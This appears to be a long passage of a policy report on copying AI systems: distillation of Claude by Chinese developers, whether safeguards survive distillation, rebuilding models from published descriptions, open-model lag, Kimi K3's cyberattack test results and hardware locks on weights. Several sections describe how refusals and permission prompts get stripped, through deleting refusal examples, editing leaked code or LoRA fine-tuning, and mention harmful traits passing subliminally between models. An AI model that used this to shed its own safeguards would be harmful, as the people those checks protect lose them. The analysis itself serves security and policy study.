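| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.02% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 0.8 billion | 0.003% |

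The assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange could be far too low for long programming tasks. At 20,000, Alibaba's total would be about a tenth of a pretraining run, though much of that would be Alibaba's own prompts and files, not Claude's answers. The agencies' advisory supports a lower figure. It refers to billions of tokens taken since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

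Even these small shares can still have a large effect. The February total of 16 million exchanges was 20 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. That is a very large collection for post-training but almost nothing for pretraining, so the student model has to get most of its knowledge of language, science and programming elsewhere. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. He expects limits on computing power to affect the large pretraining runs that flagships need.

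Companies like Alibaba and Moonshot can pretrain their own models. An individual can download an open-weight model and use it as the student, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, but the result depends on how good that model already was.

The answers are cheap to buy. At Moonshot's price for K3's output, $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. The agencies object in their advisory that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it acquired through distillation. By this estimate, the fees for that data would add less than a tenth to the figure. The developer of the second system saves much more by not having to pay for the research and training behind the teacher, which the teacher's developer paid for.

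### Law and countermeasures

Distillation itself is not illegal, as The Straits Times notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) pointed out in June that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic's own record complicates its complaint about distillation. In 2025 it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

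Members of Congress have proposed new laws. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A second bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. It went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

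The strongest rule so far restricts access to chips rather than to AI systems' answers. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips. Operators that were already providing such services have until February 2027 to get permission.

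The same Reuters article has the best available evidence on how much distillation matters, though its sources are unnamed. One said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.AI had fallen behind on its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another said they had also slowed Moonshot. If losing access to the answers delays a model, the answers must have been helping to build it. But Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and the new chip rule could delay the flagship further, so the article doesn't show how much of any delay comes from losing the answers alone.

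Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) had predicted in July that the United States would not win this contest. A company can protect its own models' answers, but a distiller needs only one good model whose answers are unprotected.

### Whether the safety features carry over

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it had strengthened the claim to say that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no measurements with either statement. The claim is clearly right about some safety features but less certain about others.

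Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a student model trained on the teacher's answers can't inherit them. The student may also have dangerous knowledge that the developer left out of the teacher's training, because it gets most of its knowledge from its own pretraining. If that pretraining included detailed biology, training on the answers of a teacher that lacks the subject won't remove it.

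It is harder to predict whether a student model will learn trained refusals, because that depends on whether they appear in the examples. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than the models they started from. Someone who copied a broad sample of a chatbot's conversations would therefore copy some of its caution. The campaigns that Anthropic describes were much narrower, covering programming, tool use and reasoning. Few of those exchanges would have contained a refusal, and a developer that didn't want any could delete them.

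Refusals might still spread through examples that have nothing to do with safety. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

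The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start with the same weights and one is changed slightly, a small enough training step on any of the changed model's outputs moves the other in the same direction. Models with unrelated weights lack this shared starting point, so the numbers carry no hidden information that the student can use.

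Claude and the Chinese companies' models presumably have different base models. If so, Claude's refusals are unlikely to reach a student through ordinary programming examples. This inference supports Anthropic's position, but the study didn't test refusals. But if a developer has published both an open-weight model and its base version, someone who trains the base version on the finished model's answers could unknowingly carry over some of its caution. If they had first removed the finished model's refusals, its willingness to help with anything might carry over instead.

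Tests of distilled models are consistent with this but don't isolate the cause. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was less safe than the Llama model it was built from. R1 had fairly weak safeguards, so it had little safety to pass on. In *TamperBench*, even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals, so the distilled model may have become less safe simply because it had more training, regardless of the teacher.

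Anthropic also makes the more worrying claim that, in its own experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the examples contained little about either subject, because better reasoning is useful for almost everything. This fits the results from *s1*, where a few examples helped a model use what it already knew. It also suggests that a student model would gain less if its developer had thoroughly filtered its pretraining data, since reasoning can't easily replace missing facts.

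The student's developer can add its own safeguards. Moonshot filtered security material out of some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, regardless of what the model had learned from Claude. Developers can also use a teacher to produce restrictions they want. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude take politically sensitive questions and write alternatives that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

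Anthropic may already have much of what it needs to test its claim, since it has distilled its own models for research. It could take three copies of a base model unrelated to Claude, train one on Claude's answers to harmless programming tasks, train another on answers to the same tasks from a different source, and leave the third alone. If the first copy refused dangerous requests no more often than the second, Claude's refusals would not have carried over. A fourth copy, trained on Claude's full probabilities and unsummarised reasoning, would show how much more someone could learn by stealing the weights than by buying answers. If the first copy also matched Claude on subjects that the examples didn't cover, buying answers would be enough to build an equivalent system, and there would be little reason to steal the weights. The 2023 imitation results suggest that the first copy would fall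 well short of Claude on those subjects.

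## How others have rebuilt AI systems from descriptions alone

Some developers have only a written account of how a rival built its model, without the model's weights or a large collection of its answers. Outside teams have rebuilt several language models from such accounts, sometimes within months. Their copies often came close to the originals on standard tests, though most were small, and some had faults because the account left out a detail. Even so, the teams did better than earlier studies of lasers and nuclear weapons would suggest.

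### The case that know-how resists copying

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. No team succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who got a laser working had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from someone who knew the design but hadn't built the laser wasn't enough.

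In later work, Collins explained that early builders had not realised certain wires in their own design had to be short. A newcomer could follow the circuit diagram exactly, use longer wires and get no beam. Collins concluded that much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with those who already have it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had powerful computer simulations, but they needed judgement built up through years of designing and testing to know when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped doing this work, some of the skill would die out, and later designers would have to reinvent it.

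They also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it didn't test its own version until August 1949, four years after the first American test. It also had to find uranium and produce plutonium, so missing skill wasn't the only cause of the delay.

One reason to expect AI know-how to spread more easily is that researchers change employers and talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and their RAND colleagues identified 44 ways for an outsider to obtain a developer's algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted thought that using people as sources was highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Staff can also reveal an idea by accident, in a conversation or a conference talk.

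Much of an AI developer's skill also ends up in code. A circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire, but a training program can't run without a value for every setting. Someone who copies the program gets those values, even if nobody understands why they work.

Later builders also know that success is possible, so they can treat a failed attempt as a mistake to fix and keep going. The Soviet designers knew this too but still needed years.

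### GPT-3 and Meta's training log

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. It gave the model's size, architecture and main training settings and outlined the training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights or training code. Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

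Google's laboratory DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though it didn't announce the model for another year. Most of the comparable models in Cottier's study were also their developers' own designs rather than exact copies of GPT-3. He found that the main obstacles were getting enough computing power and finding engineers who could run training at that scale.

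Meta did try to copy GPT-3 closely. It released OPT, which also has 175 billion weights, in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's paper. It also published the team's log of the training run, which shows how much the team had to work out beyond what OpenAI's paper described. Over about two months, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Sometimes the model's errors suddenly grew, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and continue training with smaller adjustments to the weights. The run used 992 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) for about 809,000 chip-hours in total, which would have taken 34 days without interruptions.

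The team's early attempts were unstable, and it fixed part of the problem by switching to settings that other developers had published. Some of the knowledge the team lacked was therefore already in print, but the engineers had to find out through failed runs which advice to follow.

Meta reported that OPT did about as well as GPT-3 on average across 14 language tasks when neither model saw any worked examples, and somewhat worse when both did. Stanford University's HELM project later found a larger gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25%, OPT scored about 32% and GPT-3 about 42%. Meta had to assemble its own training data because OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's, so some of this gap may come from the data rather than a lack of skill at Meta.

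### LLaMA, which leaked and was also rebuilt

Meta's LLaMA models allow a direct comparison between having a model's weights and having only its description, because outsiders soon had both. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan.

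Altered versions of LLaMA appeared within weeks. On 13 March, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that it had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. Vicuna, a chatbot based on the 13-billion-weight model, followed at the end of the month. The Stanford team was eligible to get the weights through Meta's programme, so not all of this work depended on the leak, but every such project needed the weights.

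Other teams wanted a model they could share without Meta's restrictions, so they had to build one from scratch. They started from Meta's paper, which listed seven sources of training data and the share of each. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67%, and another web collection called C4 supplied 15%. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, research papers 2.5% and the question-and-answer site StackExchange 2%. Researchers who tried to estimate a model's data mixture from its outputs got far less accurate figures than those in the paper.

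The company Together and several partners used the list to create RedPajama, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens released on 17 April. Meta had not published every detail of its filtering, such as which web archives it used, so the RedPajama team made its own choices and adjusted its filters to get roughly as many tokens from each source as Meta had reported. Most sources came close to Meta's figures, but RedPajama had 59 billion tokens of GitHub code, while LLaMA had about 100 billion.

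Two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, then trained OpenLLaMA on this dataset, using the architecture and settings in Meta's paper. They finished models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights by mid-June, less than four months after Meta's announcement. On a set of standard tests, their 7-billion-weight model averaged 55% and their 13-billion-weight model 57%, the same as Meta's models of those sizes.

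The first versions of OpenLLaMA had a serious fault that these averages did not show. Their tokenizer merged consecutive spaces into one, which makes little difference in ordinary prose but ruins code in languages that use spaces to show structure. This made them unsuitable for writing code, and the researchers corrected the problem in later versions. As with Collins's wires, the builders had overlooked a small detail, but they fixed it without needing to work alongside Meta's engineers.

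Together also trained its own 7-billion-weight model on the RedPajama data. It scored about four points lower than LLaMA on HELM's tests. The team thought its older chips were partly responsible, because they couldn't use the number format that developers prefer for stable training.

The weights still helped these projects in one way, since the Berkeley team could run LLaMA on the same tests as its copy to see how close the copy was. But neither project rebuilt the 65-billion-weight model, which had taken Meta about a million chip-hours to train. There was much less reason to try after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

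### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing details

Developers can sometimes catch up with very little description. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 with test results but almost no account of its training. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a programming test called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek may have had some help from OpenAI's answers, as Microsoft's researchers suspected, but OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning.

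DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its method, but not its training data or code. In the simplest version of the method, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce this in *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025). The team started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in one experiment, where it scored 47% on a 2024 mathematics contest.

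The team's first version reached only 30%. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and looked for improvements. Changing how the training handled overlong answers and weighted each token raised the score to 42%. The team then stopped training the model on problems it always or never solved, because it learned nothing from them. This raised the score to 50%, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The team published these results in March 2025, two months after R1's release.

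This is good evidence that the published description was incomplete and that a skilled team could fill the gaps without DeepSeek's help. But the copy covered one stage of training on a medium-sized model, and the full R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and related work at $294,000, in addition to the $5.6 million final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. V3's weights were public, so nobody had to repeat that run. Hugging Face's Open R1 project aimed to reproduce the whole method. By May 2025, it had matched one of DeepSeek's small distilled models by training on R1's answers, but it had not rebuilt R1.

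### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked source code for its programming assistant, Claude Code, but not the model it uses. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. A public release included a debugging file that readers could use to recover about half a million lines of the program's source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak had not exposed customer data or passwords.

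Programmers quickly shared copies, and some rewrote the tool in other programming languages within days. They could study how Anthropic manages long tasks, gives the model tools and decides when to ask the user for permission. But the leak did not include Claude's weights. A copied program had to either use a different model or connect to Claude through Anthropic's service, where the filters and trained refusals still applied.

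Anyone running such a copy can remove its requests for permission, since those are part of the program. The leak is therefore useful to someone who already has a capable model without refusals and wants software to run it, but it does very little for someone who wants Claude itself without its safety features.

### Separating missing skill from missing information

The AI cases don't show how much tacit knowledge matters, because the copiers also lacked data, chips or ordinary written details. An experiment could separate the effect of tacit knowledge from the effects of these other gaps. A developer would train a model with a new, unpublished recipe and give three equally skilled outside teams the same data and chips. One team would get a written description, another the description and the code, and the last the description and two weeks with the engineers who trained the model.

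If the team with only the description matched the original using, say, no more than 10% extra computing, tacit knowledge would be a small obstacle. If only the team that met the engineers came close, Collins's finding would apply to AI too. The smallest LLaMA took 82,432 A100 chip-hours to train. That would cost about $165,000 at $2 an hour, Hyperstack's discounted rate for newer chips, so a research funder could afford several such runs. The result might not hold for the largest models. Many of OPT's problems arose because nearly a thousand chips had to work together for weeks, and the largest runs now use far more chips.

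### How quickly open models catch up

Someone deciding whether to steal a model needs to know how soon they could get an equally good one without stealing it. The best available measure is the lag between closed and open-weight models. Distillation, shared research and staff who change jobs help shorten that lag, so a developer working from descriptions alone would probably take longer.

The research organisation Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The open models scored eight points lower on average, about the difference between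 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models could count as level under Epoch's main test. If an open model had to score higher to count as having caught up, the average lag would be six months.

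Others have made similar comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers computer security. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has assessed several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index limited to computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis.

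| Date | Tester | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Computer security | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
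| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The British estimate is a range partly because it comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that might take an expert 20 hours, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

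Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If Epoch AI's four-month estimate were too low by the same factor, the true lag would be nearly eight months, which is what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

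All these studies also compare open models with closed models that the public can use. A developer may have had a better model for months before releasing it, so someone who steals an unreleased model may get a longer lead than the table suggests.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model can keep its advantage for a long time even when the measured lag between closed and free models is short. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, came 71 days after the first closed model at its level. But in the WeirdML analysis, the same Llama model was the first free model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 when it came out would have been ahead of every free model for all that time.

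The difference arises because open developers release strong models only occasionally. The lag is smallest when measured on the day of a release, and it grows until the next one. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. For a thief, the useful figure is the time from the theft until some free model does the same job, and nobody can know that in advance.

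The lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that new limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could increase it to nine months. It cites another Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed that index in ways that hurt the Chinese models, so the new tests account for some of the gap. Nine months is a forecast, and Raschka's measurements don't show it yet.

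### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They compared it with closed American models, on which they had switched off the filters and other system-level safeguards. The results so come close to showing what a thief of those models would have gained over someone who downloaded K3.

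*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each step towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

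The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated attack that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2, which has 32 steps and takes place on a company network of about 20 machines. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so real companies would usually be harder to attack.

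K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Anyone who wanted a hacking tool in July could therefore download one with no effective restrictions, but a stolen American model would have been much more capable. The claim that theft changes little fits K3's scores on general tests much better than its scores here. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, though the institutes' results don't show whether it does.

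Three months later, most of that gap seemed to have closed. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and Moonshot's own ExploitBench score for the model was 74.7. If Moonshot ran the test the same way the institutes did, an open-weight model had nearly reached the July average of the leading American models, despite Moonshot's filtering. But the leading closed models had also improved by then.

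An open model can be dangerous even when it is well behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

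### Who can afford to rebuild

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for every token of training text:

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

K3 has 104 billion active weights. If Moonshot trained it on about 31 trillion tokens, as other developers' published recipes suggest, pretraining took 6 × 104 billion × 31 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, operations. An H100 in a large training run might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed. At that speed, pretraining would take 13 million chip-hours and cost $27 million at $2 an hour.

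The table gives similar estimates for other models. Meta reported the chip-hours for LLaMA and OPT, which it trained on A100s. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are based on Epoch AI's estimates of their total operations, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 82,000 | $165,000 |
| OPT, 175 billion weights | 809,000 | $1.6 million |
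| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.0 million | $8 million |
| Kimi K3 | 13 million | $27 million |
| GPT-5 | 46 million | $92 million |

The same method gives an estimate of $4.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, so the estimates are probably about right. The estimates leave out staff, data, post-training and failed runs, which together can cost far more than the final run. A team with a good description can skip some of the failed runs.

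Later developers often need less computing than the first one did. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150.0 from the previous August, and is estimated to have used about an eleventh as much computing. Some of that saving may have come from distillation.

An individual could perhaps raise the money to rebuild the smallest LLaMA, but not a current leading model. One person can still reproduce a method on a small scale. In January 2025, a group led by Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, used R1's approach to train a 3-billion-weight model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30. Someone who wants a strong general model would do better to download one than to rebuild one.

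A well-funded company could afford a model like K2.5 or K3, though it would also need the engineers, and a state could afford any model in the table. Access to chips may limit them more than money does. A Chinese company can rent only about 750 H100s overseas before the American licence rule applies. Training Kimi K2.5 on that many chips would take about seven months, and training K3 would take about two years, by which time the model it was meant to match would be long out of date.

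## Whether copying the hardware copies the system

A holder who can't buy enough chips might consider making them from a captured machine or its plans. Sometimes a machine is all the holder has, because a thief or an enemy soldier can take a phone, a drone or a server without breaking into the developer's network. A copy of that machine will work as an AI system only if it includes the model's weights, which depends on where the original machine stores them. In the table, "hardware" means the physical parts without stored data.

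| Machine | Where the learned content is | What an exact copy of the hardware would have |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre server | On disks, from which software loads it into the chips | No model |
| Phone, car or drone | In the device's own storage, sometimes encrypted | No model |
| Chip with a fixed model | In the circuit itself | The full model |
| Analogue machine that learns on its own hardware | In settings that suit one device's irregularities | The design, without settings that work |

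### Chips that hold no model

A factory that copied the NVIDIA H100 perfectly would produce a chip that contained no part of any AI model. An H100 leaves the factory with circuits for arithmetic and empty memory. The operator's software then loads a model's weights into that memory from a disk or a network, and the memory loses them when the power goes off. The same chip can run Kimi K3 in the morning and a competitor's model in the afternoon. Copies of the chip would still be valuable in a country where export controls make H100s scarce.

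Models can move between machines because each processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of the operations it can carry out. Programmers write for this list, so the same program can run on different circuits. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) defines "immortal" computation, a term from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as anything a machine does by combining operations from such a list. Kleiner examines whether consciousness could be a computation of this kind, but the definition also applies to a stolen model, whose weights will run on another machine if the first one breaks.

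A thief who has the weights therefore doesn't need the developer's machines. For example, a thief with access to a server like Hyperstack's, which has all of K3 on its disk, could steal the model without taking the chips.

### Devices that carry their weights with them

Phones, cars and drones often have to work without a connection, so they store the model's weights on board, which limits its size. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a phone, while K3 takes up about 390 times as much. Someone who captures a phone will usually find a small general model, and probably could have downloaded one as good for free. A captured drone or car may be more useful, because its developer may have trained the model to steer or recognise targets using recordings that nobody else has. In that case, no open-weight model would do the same job.

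Developers can make the stored weights useless on any other hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways to do this, which it calls soft and hard locks.

A soft lock lets the model run on other hardware, but slowly or badly. Many chips run models faster if the developer sets some of the weights to zero or rounds them to fewer bits, and chips differ in which of these methods they support. Clifford and colleagues trained models to work well with one method and fail with another. One small image-recognition model got 93% of its answers right with the permitted method and about 10% with the other, no better than guessing among ten categories. The lock didn't work when the two methods were both 8-bit number formats, and the model was then right only about half the time even with the permitted one.

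Soft locks are cheap to create, but they add little to a thief's costs. When the researchers ran a language model with 2.7 billion weights without the hardware support it was meant for, its speed fell from 4,692 tokens a second to 2,468. If K3 slowed by the same factor, a thief would pay about $120 for work that cost Hyperstack $64. Further training also restored most of the lost accuracy in some but not all cases.

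A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key that comes from the hardware. The developer measures a property of the chip that is consistent on that hardware but different elsewhere, such as the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a long series of additions, the tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic, or the pattern its memory cells settle into when the power comes on. The device stores only the scrambled weights and unscrambles them as it loads them. With the wrong key, the model does no better than guessing.

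A lock may accept many devices or only one, depending on which hardware property the developer chooses. Two NVIDIA cards built around the same processor, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave exactly the same cycle count, so a lock based on that count would accept either. The pattern in the memory cells can identify one particular chip. Clifford and colleagues judge that someone who has the scrambled weights but not the device could not feasibly undo a lock based on that pattern.

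Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker without the authorised hardware, and they write that none of their locks provides security on its own. Someone who has captured a drone is in a much better position than that attacker, because they can switch it on and use it. But they can't easily run the model on a thousand other machines or train it further, because the readable weights exist only inside the device while it is working. For someone who wants the model without its refusals, this lack of access to the weights is a bigger obstacle than the refusals themselves.

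Clifford and colleagues leave protection against physical attackers to other methods, mainly trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor, and the confidential computing that Brundage hopes for depends on them. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they could defeat these areas in current Intel and AMD server processors with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack also undermined confidential computing on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied, fairly, that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks, so owners cannot rely on them to protect a stolen server.

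### Chips with the model built in

The Canadian company Taalas makes chips that can each run only one model. Its founder, Ljubisa Bajic, objects in *The path to ubiquitous AI* to the usual separation of memory from computing, because fetching data from a separate memory chip is thousands of times slower than fetching it from the same chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas's chips "cast a model's weights and dataflow into transistors", so they have no separate store of weights to fetch.

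Taalas's first chip, the HC1, came out in February 2026 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. Taalas measured it at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, which it says is nearly ten times faster than the best alternative. The chip stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits, so the model takes up between 3 and 6 gigabytes. Bajic admits that this rounding makes the answers somewhat worse than the same model gives on an ordinary chip.

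A faithful copy of the HC1 would also copy this version of Llama, including its knowledge and every refusal Meta trained into it. Channel Insider's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Expand AI Inference Roadmap* reports that Taalas changes only a small number of the chip's layers when it switches to a new model. The other layers are the same for every model, so someone who copied only those would have a chip without a model.

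Few people would have reason to copy the chip. Taalas had it made on an advanced production line in Taiwan, and anyone copying it would need a similar line. Anyone able to read the weights out of the circuit could run them on ordinary chips instead. Llama is also free to download, so for now someone who stole an HC1 would learn nothing secret. That would change if a closed developer sold chips with its own model inside, because each buyer would have a complete physical copy of the weights.

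Building the weights into the HC1's circuits doesn't make the model's refusals permanent, because the chip supports LoRA, the kind of fine-tuning that Lermen and colleagues used to remove a larger Llama model's refusals. A designer could leave out LoRA support, but then the developer couldn't correct the model's faults on the chip either. A developer who found a serious flaw in the safety training would have to make new chips, which takes about two months, and persuade customers to return the old ones.

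The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported in November that AMD had completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own AI chips but has not said when, or which models it will build into the chips.

### Machines whose learning dies with them

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes an analogue machine that nobody could copy in the ordinary way. A digital chip stores a weight as ones and zeros and treats any voltage near the upper level as a one, so small differences between two chips don't affect the result. This exactness takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Hinton points out that a machine could use far less power if it gave up the exactness and calculated with analogue signals, as brains do.

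An analogue machine does arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltage and current. It might store a weight as a component's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The current through the component is then the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents add where wires meet. But no two components are exactly alike, and an analogue circuit has no step that rounds the differences away.

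Suppose a task requires the machine to multiply one signal by 2 and another by 3. In machine A, the first component is 10% stronger than its setting and the second is 10% weaker. Training doesn't measure these faults. It adjusts each setting until the answers come out right:

first setting = 2 ÷ 1.10 = 1.818

second setting = 3 ÷ 0.90 = 3.333

Now someone copies these settings exactly into machine B, which has the same design. Its first component happens to be 5% weak and its second 5% strong:

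first result = 1.818 × 0.95 = 1.727, which is 14% too low

second result = 3.333 × 1.05 = 3.500, which is 17% too high

A large network passes its signals through many layers of such components, so the errors build up. Machine B therefore gives bad answers even though it has perfect copies of A's settings.

With two components, the copier could measure all four faults and correct the settings by division. A large machine might have billions of components, some of which respond unevenly at different voltages or interfere with their neighbours. Hinton wants a learning procedure that can exploit such properties without a good model of them, so the machine's builders might never measure them, in which case there would be no record for the copier to steal.

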